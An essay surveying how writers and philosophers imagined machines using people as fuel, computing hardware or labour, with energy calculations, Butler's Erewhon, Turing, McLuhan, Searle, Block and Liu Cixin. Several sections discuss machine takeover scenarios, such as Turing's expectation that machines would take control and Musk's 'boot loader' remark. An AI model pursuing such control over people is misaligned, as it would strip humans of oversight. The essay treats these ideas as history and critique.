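# Humans as fuel, hardware or labour for intelligent machines

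## Four ways a machine could use people

Since the 1860s, writers and philosophers have imagined intelligent machines that have some use for human beings, in satire, novels, films and plain forecasts. A few of the arrangements they imagined now exist on a small scale, as laboratory devices or paid services. All of the imagined arrangements raise the question of why an intelligent machine would keep, use or consume people at all. A machine might get whatever people could supply from other sources, such as energy from sunlight or coal, computation from chips and work from motors. An answer must therefore name something that people provide and give a reason for getting it from them.

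### The four uses

In fuel use, a machine draws energy from human bodies as heat, as electricity, or by burning or digesting tissue. The machines in the film *The Matrix*, for example, keep people as batteries. In hardware use, a machine runs its computation on people or on human brain tissue. For example, a program might send its calculations to the brains of sleeping people. Human neurons would then be its substrate, the physical material that a process runs on, instead of silicon. Labour use covers physical work that a machine cannot do, including building and repairing machines. The satirist Samuel Butler imagined machines that reproduce through the people who build them. A courier who collects a parcel for a program is also an example of labour use.

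The last way is raw-material use, in which a machine takes the matter, land or energy that people depend on without needing the people themselves. A machine that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would starve everyone fed by that land, and would gain nothing from their presence.

A machine that uses people as fuel, hardware or labour has a reason to keep at least some of them alive, much as a farmer has a reason to keep a herd. It may still treat them badly, and the reason lasts only while people remain the best source of what it needs. Raw-material use gives the machine no such reason, because people merely occupy something it can use. Their survival matters to it only to the extent that they get in the way.

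The distinction between fuel and raw material is not always clear. A machine that burned any organic matter within reach, including people, would get energy from human bodies, but firewood would serve it equally well. A reasonable test is whether the machine would make any effort to have more people.

### What goes into a body and what comes out

Energy can change form, but the total stays the same. UCF's *Work, Energy, and Power in Humans*, a chapter of a physics textbook, applies this rule to the body, where the chemical energy in food becomes work, heat or stored fat. By far the largest share becomes heat. So a machine that keeps people alive and draws energy from them can never get more than their food contained, plus whatever energy their bodies held when it acquired them.

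Conservation of energy limits how much work a body can return from its food, but a machine could still use bodies to convert energy into a more useful form. An ox, for example, turns grass, which cannot power a plough directly, into pulling. The farmer gets back much less energy than the grass contained but may still find the exchange worthwhile. Whether human output is worth having depends on what else the machine could have done with the food.

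To put numbers on this one needs the metabolic power of a person, which is the rate at which a body turns food energy into heat and work. UBC, the University of British Columbia, puts it at about 2,000 kilocalories a day for an adult at complete rest. A kilocalorie (the "calorie" on food packets) is 4,184 joules, a day has 86,400 seconds, and a watt is one joule per second, so:

2,000 × 4,184 J ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 97 W

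The usual round figure is 100 watts per person, and although people vary, it is close enough for a comparison with a power station. The UCF chapter gives 85 watts for the basal rate, the minimum a resting body needs, and 120 watts for a man sitting still. Pavlidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Revised Harris–Benedict Equation*, measured the resting rates of 722 adults from their breathing and found averages of roughly 1,500 kilocalories a day for women and 2,000 for men, or 73 and 97 watts. So 100 watts is slightly high for a mixed population lying still. It is too low for a day that includes moving about. The 221 adults in *Obese individuals do not underreport dietary intake to a greater extent* used an average of 2,757 kilocalories a day, or about 134 watts.

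Nearly all of this power leaves the body as heat. UBC explains that a healthy person at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as the body produces it, by radiation, by contact with air and solid surfaces, and by evaporation. According to the UCF chapter, a quarter of the energy a person uses maintains the electrical potentials of living cells, and most of that energy also turns into heat inside the body.

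The brain uses about 20 watts. Balasubramanian (2021) notes in *Brain power* that it makes up 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its metabolic load, and that the computer he was typing on needed 80 watts. Oxygen use gives a slightly lower figure. According to *Synapses*, an article on the brain's energy demand, the brain accounts for 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult consumes each minute. Each litre of oxygen corresponds to about 20 kilojoules of food energy, so 49 millilitres a minute is about 16 watts, which matches the brain's entry in UCF's breakdown by organ. The 20-watt figure is therefore rounded up, as a fifth of a round 100 watts for the whole body.

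The brain consumes these watts, and nobody could tap them as an output. Its value as hardware would lie in the computing it does with them. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* that the brain performs the equivalent of a billion billion mathematical operations per second on 20 watts. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an operation, since neurons do not work through arithmetic instructions as a chip does. The rest of a living person's body uses another 80 watts or so, which a machine that used whole people would also have to supply. Neurons in a dish avoid that demand but add others, because something else must do the work of the heart, lungs and kidneys.

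A machine could also use up the body once, as a store of energy. The best available estimate of how much energy it holds comes from an archaeology paper, *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (Cole, 2017). Cole combined published chemical analyses of four men's bodies, with an average weight of 66 kilograms, and counted 4 kilocalories for each gram of protein and 9 for each gram of fat. The whole body came to 143,771 kilocalories, or about 602 megajoules, which is the relevant total for a machine that could use everything. The parts that people regularly ate, judging by ethnographic and archaeological accounts, came to 125,822 kilocalories, or 526 megajoules. Just over a third of the whole-body total is in less than nine kilograms of fatty tissue, so the figure would vary considerably with a person's build.

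Four men are a very small sample, and Cole had no comparable data for women or children. His numbers are also food values. A furnace would get somewhat more energy from the protein than digestion does, but would use some of that gain to boil off the body's water. The estimate seems safe enough as an order of magnitude.

An energy of 602 megajoules equals 167 kilowatt-hours. An adult at rest, using 2,000 kilocalories a day, gets through that much food energy in 72 days. Using the body heat of living people therefore requires a continuous supply of food, while burning a body yields energy only once, and that body took years of eating to build.

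People used for labour would supply energy as work done by their muscles. *The Human Machine*, a set of UCSD physics lecture notes, reports that muscles turn 18 to 26% of the energy they use into mechanical work. A person digging or cycling hard for eight hours averages 60 to 70 watts. Sustaining 100 watts for much of the day is very hard and would more than double what a person normally eats. The best athletes might sustain 200 watts for hours.

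These are small amounts of power, but people rarely hire one another for power. An exercise in the UCF chapter concerns the Great Pyramid, which historians estimate took some 20,000 workers 20 years to build. The energy stored in its raised stone is about 2.5 trillion joules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in 42 minutes. That energy alone would not have built the pyramid, because the builders also had to cut, steer and place the stones, and joules are a poor measure of that work.

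### How much of the heat can do work

A machine that wants to run a motor or a chip needs work or electricity, and heat converts into these only in part. Heat flows by itself from hot things to cold ones. A heat engine, such as the steam turbine in a power station, sits in that flow and diverts some of it into work. The rest has to pass on to the cold side as waste. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, worked out in 1824 how large the diverted share can be, and his result is known as the Carnot limit:

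largest possible share = 1 − Tcold / Thot

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. The formula comes from the share of heat that an engine turns into work, which is one minus the ratio of heat out to heat in. In a perfect engine, that ratio equals the ratio of the colder temperature to the hotter one.

OpenStax's *Carnot’s Perfect Heat Engine* gives the example of a nuclear reactor with water at 300°C (573 K) and a cold side at 27°C (300 K). An engine running between those temperatures can turn at most 1 − 300/573, or 47.6%, of the heat into work. A typical nuclear station manages about 35%. Real engines usually reach at best about 0.7 of the limit, because friction and turbulence waste some of the heat, and an engine that reached the limit exactly would have to run so slowly that it delivered no power.

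The share of heat that can become work approaches zero as the hot and cold temperatures approach each other and their ratio approaches one. A reactor has a gap of 273 degrees. The human body's core is at 37°C, but according to UBC its skin must be at about 33°C to keep heat flowing outward, so the gap between the skin and an ordinary room is about 12 degrees. Burning the same tissue would release heat at several hundred degrees, and a much larger share of that heat could become work.

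The limit applies only to energy that arrives as heat. Muscles convert chemical energy directly into motion, so they can reach 18 to 26% efficiency at body temperature. A fuel cell likewise makes electricity from chemicals without first making heat. How much useful energy a machine could get from a person therefore depends largely on the form in which the energy leaves the body.

### Pictures, analyses and three questions

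People present these possibilities in two ways. Speculative framing presents a possible future as a picture or story, without showing why it is likely. A risk analysis is an argument that states its mechanism, assumptions and quantities, so that readers can check or disprove each one. Both terms describe how a claim is presented, not whether it is true.

The same idea can be presented as a picture or in enough detail for a critic to assess. "Machines will one day farm us" is a picture. A detailed version would include the kind of machine, what it lacks, how many watts or hours of work each person would supply, and the resources needed to keep that person.

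Three questions cover most of what a picture of a machine using people leaves out: what the machine would gain, how much it would gain, and what alternative would take fewer resources.

The answer to the first question places a case under one or more of the four uses. The second question needs a unit, which depends on the use: watts or joules for fuel, computation for hardware, finished tasks for labour, and land, mass or energy for raw material. It also needs a net figure, after subtracting the food, shelter and guarding that the machine has to provide. The third question is usually the hardest, because people have to be compared with the alternatives this machine has at this time. The same errand may be much harder for a program that has no body than for one that controls a robot factory. An answer that is right for one program may therefore be wrong for the other, and either answer may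 change as the alternatives improve.

Cole's study happens to follow the same three steps in a case without machines, where the possible gain was food. The muscle of one man holds about 32,400 kilocalories, enough to feed a band of 25 men for roughly half a day. A horse would have fed the same band for more than three days and a mammoth for 60, and neither animal could match the hunters' intelligence when trying to escape or fight back.

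The cut-marked bones show that some of these groups did process human bodies, so the poor return does not prove that cannibalism never happened. Cole took it as evidence that hunger alone explained the practice badly, and he thought social reasons, such as competition between groups, were more likely. Likewise, when the consumer is a machine, a poor result on the third question counts against only one motive for using people, and anyone who still expects machines to use them has to supply a different one.

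## Samuel Butler's machines that breed through people

The earliest of these imagined arrangements uses people as labour to make more machines. Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, described it in a letter to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. The letter was titled "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius"; Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it. He later expanded the idea in the novel *Erewhon* (1872, revised 1901), whose narrator visits a country where people long ago destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Three chapters are mostly the narrator's translation of "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that led them to destroy the machines.

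### The argument

Butler understood the theory he was borrowing. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and in December 1862 Butler explained it to readers of the *Press* in a dialogue about cats. Settlers had brought cats to New Zealand, where they multiplied by eating quail. Once most of the quail were gone, the weaker and less cunning cats would starve. The survivors would pass on their slight advantages, which would add up to large differences over enough generations. Darwin came across the dialogue and sent it to a magazine editor, praising it as a clear and accurate account of his theory.

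Six months later Butler applied the same reasoning to machines. They vary, and later ones descend from earlier ones, as the watch does from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Some keep useless parts inherited from an ancestor. *Erewhon* gives the example of a small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat so that a hot pipe could stand on a table without marking it. Designs survive when people find them useful. Butler wrote in the 1863 letter that "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals.

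People both select and build the machines, and "The Book of the Machines", the Erewhonian treatise, argues that competition keeps them doing so. Machines cannot struggle with one another for survival, but their owners compete, and an owner who keeps inferior machines falls behind and may be ruined. Every owner therefore has a reason to improve machinery, even one who would prefer a world with less of it.

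One objection is that machines have no offspring. The treatise answers with the example of red clover, which relies on the humble bee (bumblebee) to fertilise it. Nobody concludes for that reason that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and the treatise asks, "then why not we part of that of the machines?"

The author argues that machines can reproduce without directly producing their own kind, so it doesn't matter that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble. A butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, since it lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar, and most ants and bees leave breeding to a few members of the colony. He thinks a steam engine is more like a city than a single creature, because each part comes from its own specialised makers and another group puts the parts together.

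Earlier in the treatise, its author wonders whether people might become parasites on the machines, each an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The phrase leaves it unclear who lives off whom, because aphids feed on plants, but ants stroke some kinds of aphid to get a sugary liquid from them.

In Butler's account, people would help machines to reproduce, feed them, repair them, and bury the dead ones or rework them into new machines. In return, people would live with machines as horses and dogs live with people, perhaps more comfortably than before. Butler rules out machines eating people, and the treatise's remarks on energy help to explain why they would not need to. A spade is powered by the bread and meat that the digger eats, and a horse-drawn plough by the horse's oats, but a steam engine burns coal directly. Machines had therefore begun to run without power from living bodies, though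 they still needed people to build and look after them.

In his 1863 letter, Butler gives two answers about how long machines would need people. He first writes that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands, and then, a few lines later, that machines depend on people only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. The second answer matters more for human safety. The treatise's author describes fellow citizens who see no cause for worry as long as people remain "profitable to the machines", but that reassurance would no longer hold once machines could build and repair one another.

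### Why no machine needs intentions

A bee visits clover for food and fertilises the plant without either intending it. In the same way, a mill owner may buy a faster loom for profit, and a mechanic may build it for wages. Looms become more numerous and more elaborate, though neither the people nor the looms have that as a goal.

"The Book of the Machines" argues at length that machines might one day be conscious. It describes a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. Both seem to pursue their interests without anything we would normally call a mind. These examples are meant to make machine consciousness seem less strange, but the argument about reproduction doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

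Butler sometimes writes as though the machines were scheming, as when the treatise's author claims that "they serve that they may rule". The argument works without such lines, because competition between owners already explains why people keep building machines. The treatise's example of an engine driver, who is influenced entirely by other people, shows how little a machine has to contribute. The driver could stop the train whenever he liked, but he almost never does so unless others have given him a reason, since his employers provide his food and warmth.

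Dependence on machines can grow in the same unplanned way. The treatise predicts that if all machines and all knowledge of how to make them disappeared at once, humanity would be extinct within six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without any more food. On Butler's account, this growth also gave the engines more human attendants, without any intention on the engines' part.

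### The reply that machines are limbs

Only one Erewhonian makes a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He argues that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs", parts of the human body that people keep outside it. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He calls man a "machinate mammal" and ranks people by horse-power, because the rich can command more of these limbs than the poor.

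If he is right, the comparison with clover fails, because clover and bees are separate species that each reproduce, while a limb is part of the body that grew it. It makes little sense to say that an arm breeds through its owner. The two writers agree that people make machines and that machines change people, but they disagree about where one organism stops and another begins.

Butler had tried out this reply in 1865, in a *Press* article called "Lucubratio Ebria". It criticises a previous correspondent of the paper, Butler himself, for treating machines as animals and predicting their victory over mankind.

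The limb theory has a weakness when one person owns a machine and another tends it. A loom may extend the mill owner's reach, but the weaver who stands beside it for twelve hours is looking after someone else's limb. The theory's Erewhonian defender still fears that machines will make people's powers so equal that physical weakness no longer matters, and that the human body will waste away until it is rudimentary.

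The Erewhonians sided with the first writer. They settled on the figure of 271 years after a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle, and a civil war followed that nearly ruined the country. Sci Phi Journal points out that Frank Herbert later alluded to Butler in his novel *Dune* by naming a crusade against thinking machines the "Butlerian Jihad".

### Where the comparison with natural selection holds and fails

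Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal success in leaving copies. Machines have all of these in some form. Designs differ, drawings and trained makers pass them on, and manufacturers copy the ones that sell. The botanist Asa Gray noticed this before Butler. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, Gray in 1860 compared the evolution of species with the development of boats, and likened less suitable boats that fell out of use to extinct species.

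The likeness is weaker in the source of variation. Mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs, whereas engineers change designs to fix problems. Engineers also borrow freely between unrelated machines. They put steam engines on both boats and rails, but a mammal cannot take over an insect's wings. Machines can therefore improve much faster than animals, which supports Butler's worry about their speed, but they do so because people change them with a goal in mind.

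A larger difficulty is that people choose machines for their own ends. A farmer who breeds from the calmest cattle gets calm cattle, and selection by users should likewise produce machines that serve users rather than control them. The treatise raises this objection itself, and answers that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. People buy each machine because it helps them, and eventually they cannot live without machines.

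That answer is partly right, because choices that are sensible one at a time can add up to a situation that nobody chose and nobody can easily leave. But dependence is different from subjection. People depend on wheat at least as heavily as Butler's contemporaries depended on steam, and few would say that wheat governs them. Machines could breed through people without having intentions, but to gain what Butler calls supremacy they would have to direct people in some way, and for that they would need something like goals.

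Butler has a good explanation for why machines would need people in order to breed. In 1863 people did practically all the work of building and repairing machines. No better alternative existed, because even a machine that made parts for other machines needed people to run it and to assemble the result. The explanation holds only for machines that cannot yet do this work themselves.

### How seriously Butler meant it

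In a letter of 11 May 1872, Butler told Darwin that his theory about machines was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". In *Erewhon* he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. In the preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, he likewise denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and referred to an unnamed book guilty of the "specious misuse of analogy".

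Most of Butler's criticism of Darwin's theory came after these chapters. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) treats four books on evolution that he published between 1878 and 1887 as a substantial contribution to the subject. R. A. Streatfeild, who edited Butler's New Zealand writings, describes him as an ardent supporter of Darwin when he wrote the 1862 dialogue, and in 1865 Butler told Darwin that the *Origin* had fascinated him from the start. Some scholars still read the chapters as an attack on Darwin. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of the mathematician Alan Turing, calls "The Book of the Machines" a satire of Darwin's theory and describes Butler's literary career as a fierce critique of it.

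Butler's letter of 1872 is not conclusive, because he had an obvious motive for denying to Darwin that he had mocked him. But it fits everything else Butler wrote in those years. He also volunteered the explanation, since the book had appeared anonymously and, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the *Athenæum* announced his authorship only on 25 May.

The limb theory was more than "mere fun", however. In his 1901 preface Butler recalled that this second view of machines had led him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, the first of the four books, which he still believed to be sound. He apparently came to take the reply more seriously than the attack. His joke about analogy is still a fair warning to anyone convinced by the attack, which he wrote to show how far a string of resemblances can lead a reader.

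### Marx and *Metropolis*

Karl Marx had described people as parts of machinery a few years before Butler did, and he meant it seriously. In notebooks from 1857–58, later published as the *Grundrisse*, he described the factory as a single automaton with workers as its conscious links. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, while a factory worker serves a machine as a living appendage to a lifeless mechanism. The machine sets the pace and order of the work, and the worker does whatever it cannot yet do.

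This sounds close to Butler's picture of people who spend their lives tending engines, but Marx thought the factory owner gains, because machinery lets him get more work and more profit from the people he employs. The machine itself has no interests in Marx's account. He therefore thought that workers who smashed machines had mistaken their opponent, and that they had to learn to distinguish the machinery from the way its owners used it. The Erewhonians never made this distinction, but it still applies when a program hands out paid errands, since some person or company has usually set it to do so.

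Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) depicts the same relationship. Freder, the son of the city's ruler, goes down to the machine halls and watches an exhausted worker lose control of a huge machine, which overheats and explodes. Freder then has a vision of the machine as Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, with rows of workers climbing the steps into its burning mouth. When the vision fades, men are carrying away the injured, and replacements take over their posts.

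The machine needs people as operators, and it injures them because its owner sets a pace they cannot keep up. The Moloch scene depicts this harm. Taken literally, it shows bodies going into a furnace as fuel, but nothing else in the film suggests that the machine runs on them. The workers later destroy the central machine and flood their own quarter of the city, with their children still in it. The treatise's author had predicted similar chaos if people suddenly gave up steam.

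### What later writers did with the idea

Turing kept the ending of Butler's story but changed what leads to it. Gonçalves reports that *Erewhon* was a favourite of Turing's in his youth, and that his mother thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

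Turing expected this because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His machines win by thinking better, whereas Butler's rise because people would suffer if they stopped improving them. In Turing's account, people have little part in the outcome after the beginning, and he joked that intellectuals would be kept busy trying to understand what the machines were saying. But his 1950 paper kept one part of Butler's scheme. It proposed building a simple "child machine" and improving it through repeated changes. The experimenter's judgement would take the place of natural selection, as human use had for Butler in 1863.

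Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, returned to Butler several times. In *The Mechanical Bride*, McLuhan (1951) credits Butler with seeing in *Erewhon* that machines evolve with the help of the people who tend them, and that those people are meanwhile becoming rigid and thoughtless like machines. The second point seems to be more McLuhan's than Butler's. The treatise's author does claim that machines have shaped how people think and feel, but he worries mainly about servitude. Elsewhere in the book McLuhan looks ahead to an automatic factory that produces cars as naturally as a liver secretes bile, and such a factory would not need people to help machines reproduce.

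McLuhan's best-known version of the idea is in the chapter *The Gadget Lover* of *Understanding Media* (1964), where he writes that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world". The chapter does not name Butler, but the bee and McLuhan's earlier remarks make the debt fairly clear. In a second version of the line, later in the book, he claims that people have always played this part.

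McLuhan's surrounding argument combines two positions that Butler had opposed. He holds that every technology extends the human body, as Butler's defender of machines as extra limbs did, but also that people serve these extensions and help them reproduce. He thinks people fail to notice this because each extension numbs them to the part of themselves it replaces. He also describes the exchange as mutual, with the machine world returning people's love by giving them wealth. This may help explain why people keep buying cars, but McLuhan gives no way to measure the numbness or tell when it is absent.

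In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari drew a more abstract lesson from Butler's clover and his comparison of a steam engine to a city. If the clover's reproductive system includes a bee, the plant is not a self-contained unit, and if separate makers breed each part of an engine, the engine is not one either. They concluded that Butler had undermined both the view of organisms as special living wholes and the view of machines as fixed structures. That leaves a set of connected parts, some living and some not, and human desire is one of the things that connect them. They dropped Butler's forecast of a machine takeover altogether.

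George Dyson, a historian of technology, revived the forecast and applied it to software instead of engines. His *Darwin among the Machines* (1997) takes its title from Butler's 1863 letter. It traces the idea of evolving machines through early computing, including the work of Nils Barricelli, who in 1953 used one of the first electronic computers to let patterns of numbers copy themselves and compete. Unlike a steam engine, a program can copy itself, so it depends less on people to reproduce. Dyson expected intelligence to emerge from the whole network of computers and their users, possibly without anyone having designed it. People remain part of that system, but the claim is hard to test because he gives no clear sign by which an observer would recognise such an intelligence.

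Elon Musk gave the shortest version in August 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and added that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, hands over control and is not needed again until the next start. Musk did not mention Butler, and he gave no mechanism or date. In Butler's story, people are protected only because machines keep needing them, as clover needs bees every season. Musk's comparison removes that protection, because a superintelligence that could maintain and copy itself would need its makers only once.

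## Crowds of people acting as a computer

Butler's machines depend on human labour. If a machine used people as hardware, they would carry out the steps of its computation and would not need to know what it was for. People once did roughly this kind of work as an ordinary job, and they were called "computers".

### Human calculators

In 1757 the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, set out to compute when Halley's comet would next come closest to the Sun. The New Atlantis describes them working with goose quills at a shared table in Paris, breaking the problem into a long series of small steps. Clairaut worked on the comet's path, while the other two worked on the orbits and gravitational pull of Jupiter and Saturn.

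In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used the same principle, with a much larger staff, to produce new mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into starting numbers and instructions, and several dozen people with little training only added and subtracted. This was enough because each new entry could be worked out from earlier entries and the differences between them. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each of those gaps is 2 more than the one before. Someone who can only add can therefore find the next square by adding 2 to 9 to get 11, then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. More complicated formulas need more columns of differences but no harder arithmetic.

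De Prony's staff knew they were adding numbers for a table, but later writers imagined crowds whose members don't know what they are computing. These writers asked whether anything in such a crowd understands the result.

### Dneprov's stadium

*The Game* (1961) is a short story by a Soviet physicist who wrote as Anatoly Dneprov. The 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians agree to play a "purely mathematical game" in a Moscow stadium. The day before the game, an organiser gives everyone a binary number (one written only with ones and zeros). Professor Zarubin then seats the teams in rectangles on the grass and reads out the rules. The first player hears a string of digits from the stand and passes it left, right or backwards, depending on how it begins. Many of the others add their own number to the one they hear and use the result to choose which neighbour to pass to. The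 narrator sits between two teams and only has to pass on the first four digits of each number.

The game lasts four hours on a hot Sunday. The narrator handles about eighty numbers, and if he is typical, the crowd performs about 110,000 steps, or roughly eight a second. A bored student from Saratov walks out near the end.

The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does, but the delegates have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In English, their translation reads, "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator blames the student who left. Zarubin explains that the crowd had been imitating the Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian team held the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary. Dneprov gives the rules for only a handful of players,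 so readers cannot check whether this design would work.

Zarubin argues that the game proves machines cannot think, since the crowd translated a sentence that none of its members understood. One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that nobody expects a single neuron to think either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin asks whether "machine superthoughts" were then hanging in the air over the stadium, and Golovin sits down. He gave up too easily, because the game shows only that a system can translate a sentence without any of its parts understanding it, and as he pointed out, that is also true of a translator's brain.

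### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined one man, rather than a crowd, acting as the computer. He was criticising what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a story said that a customer stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, the program could infer that he had not eaten it.

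Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Rules in English tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he identifies them purely by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, because handling symbols by their shape doesn't supply their meaning.

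He believed machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that something with a quite different chemistry might think too. He thought understanding depends on the physical powers of whatever runs the program, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of a leaf.

The best-known answer is Golovin's, which Searle calls the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system, not the man, understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

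This response assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. A defender of the systems reply can reject that assumption and hold that the man's head now contains two speakers, one of English and one of Chinese. Searle objects that the only evidence for the Chinese speaker is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. His objection is fair, but his only independent evidence that the second speaker is absent is the man's report in English. I don't expect the room alone to persuade anyone who already accepts the systems reply to give it up, though it does show how odd its implications are.

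Others replied that the program should copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons), and concluded that there would be no understanding there either. The long dispute has drawn in many people, and by 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

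### Block's nation

Two years before Searle's paper, the philosopher Ned Block had used people instead of pipes to argue against functionalism, the view that a mental state is anything that plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame give his toy version of such a theory, in which pain is a state that is caused by skin damage, makes the sufferer cry "ouch" and sets off a further state that wrinkles the brow. Block remarked that a simple machine with artificial skin and a tape recorder could meet this description without feeling anything. A functionalist will answer that the real role of pain is far more complicated, so Block looked for a case that included all the complications.

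*The China Brain*, an extract from Block's paper "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), starts from a table that describes a person completely. Each line is a rule, such as "if the system is in state G and receives input 17, produce output 191 and go to state M". Block first imagines a hollow head full of little men who each carry out one line. He then replaces them with the people of China, about a billion at the time. Two-way radios link them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. For an hour, the nation and the body together would respond to everything exactly as the person would.

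Later versions usually have each citizen imitate one neuron, which is an improvement. A table needs a separate line for every state the system can be in, and thirty on-off switches have more than a billion joint states, so Block's guess that a billion people might be enough looks far too low. A billion people who each remember a state of their own can together represent vastly more states.

Speed is a problem for any version. NIST's figure for the brain was a billion billion operations a second. At one operation a second each, a billion people would need about 32 years to match one second of brain activity, and over 100,000 years to match Block's hour. Block answers that the time scale should not matter, since we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could follow them only with time-lapse photography. That seems right for his purpose, but speed would still matter to anyone who wanted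 to use the nation as a computer.

Block very much doubts that this system would feel anything. If it would not, functionalism is false, because the system plays every role that a person's brain plays. He admits that a lump of grey tissue looks no more likely to have feelings than a billion people with radios. But we know that brains can have feelings, because we have both, and we don't know that the nation can. The artificial body's winces are weak evidence of pain, because its designers built it to wince as we do.

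The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that China has too few people to stand in for a brain's neurons, and that they would work too slowly and get bored and careless, but it still treats the question as fair. It argues that a functionalist can reasonably deny the intuition that such a system would have no feelings, because the intuition seems to come from the system's size. An observer small enough to stand among the neurons of a brain would not see any feelings there either. Gottfried Leibniz made a similar observation around 1700 about walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill, though he concluded that no mechanism could explain perception.

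David Chalmers offered a more ambitious reply in 1995. In the podcast episode *Debating Functionalism*, Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues summarise it as a challenge to describe the experience of a being halfway between a person and Block's crowd. Suppose someone replaced your neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job. Your behaviour would never change, so you would keep insisting that you saw bright red. If your experience were fading, you would be badly wrong about your own mind despite no fault in your reasoning. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that the experience would stay. I find this the strongest reply, but like Block's, it is an argument from implausibility.

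A functionalist can also deny that the nation has a mind. Mary's Room's blog post *China brain* describes Gualtiero Piccinini's view that mental roles belong to particular kinds of physical mechanism, which people passing radio messages may not form. This view concedes a good deal to Block, because running the right program is then not enough to produce a mind. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports on a recent paper in which Block himself argues that the biology underneath the brain's computations may be necessary for consciousness.

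These philosophers mostly set aside whether a real crowd could finish the computation. They disagree about whether a crowd that did would have a mind, but a machine could use the crowd as hardware without settling that question.

### Liu Cixin's army

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), a crowd acts as a computer because its organisers need the results. The hero plays a virtual-reality game set on a planet with three suns, whose irregular motion keeps destroying civilisations. According to LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem*, players calling themselves Newton and Von Neumann persuade the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang to lend them his army so that they can predict the suns' movements.

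Von Neumann begins with three soldiers, each holding a black flag and a white one. Two signal the inputs, and the third raises a flag according to what he sees. Together they form a logic gate, the basic component of a digital computer, which turns two ones or zeros into a single one or zero. Hackaday's *Fictional Computers* (2024), which examines the television version as engineering, gives a sample rule in which the third soldier shows black if both neighbours show black, and white otherwise. If white stands for one, this is an OR gate, whose output is one when either input is.

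The full machine has ten million gates and thirty million soldiers. The soldiers stand in a square six kilometres on a side, which leaves each man 1.2 square metres. When one part of the formation breaks down during a test, the emperor has the men there executed. The army then computes for 16 months and forecasts a year of stable sunlight. The forecast seems to come true, but then the three suns line up and their combined gravity pulls everything off the planet.

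Liu evidently knew how slow such a machine would be. In an essay on the novel, Liam Title quotes a player who tried the idea with more than a hundred of his employees and decided that a computer made of people would probably be slower than doing the sums by hand.

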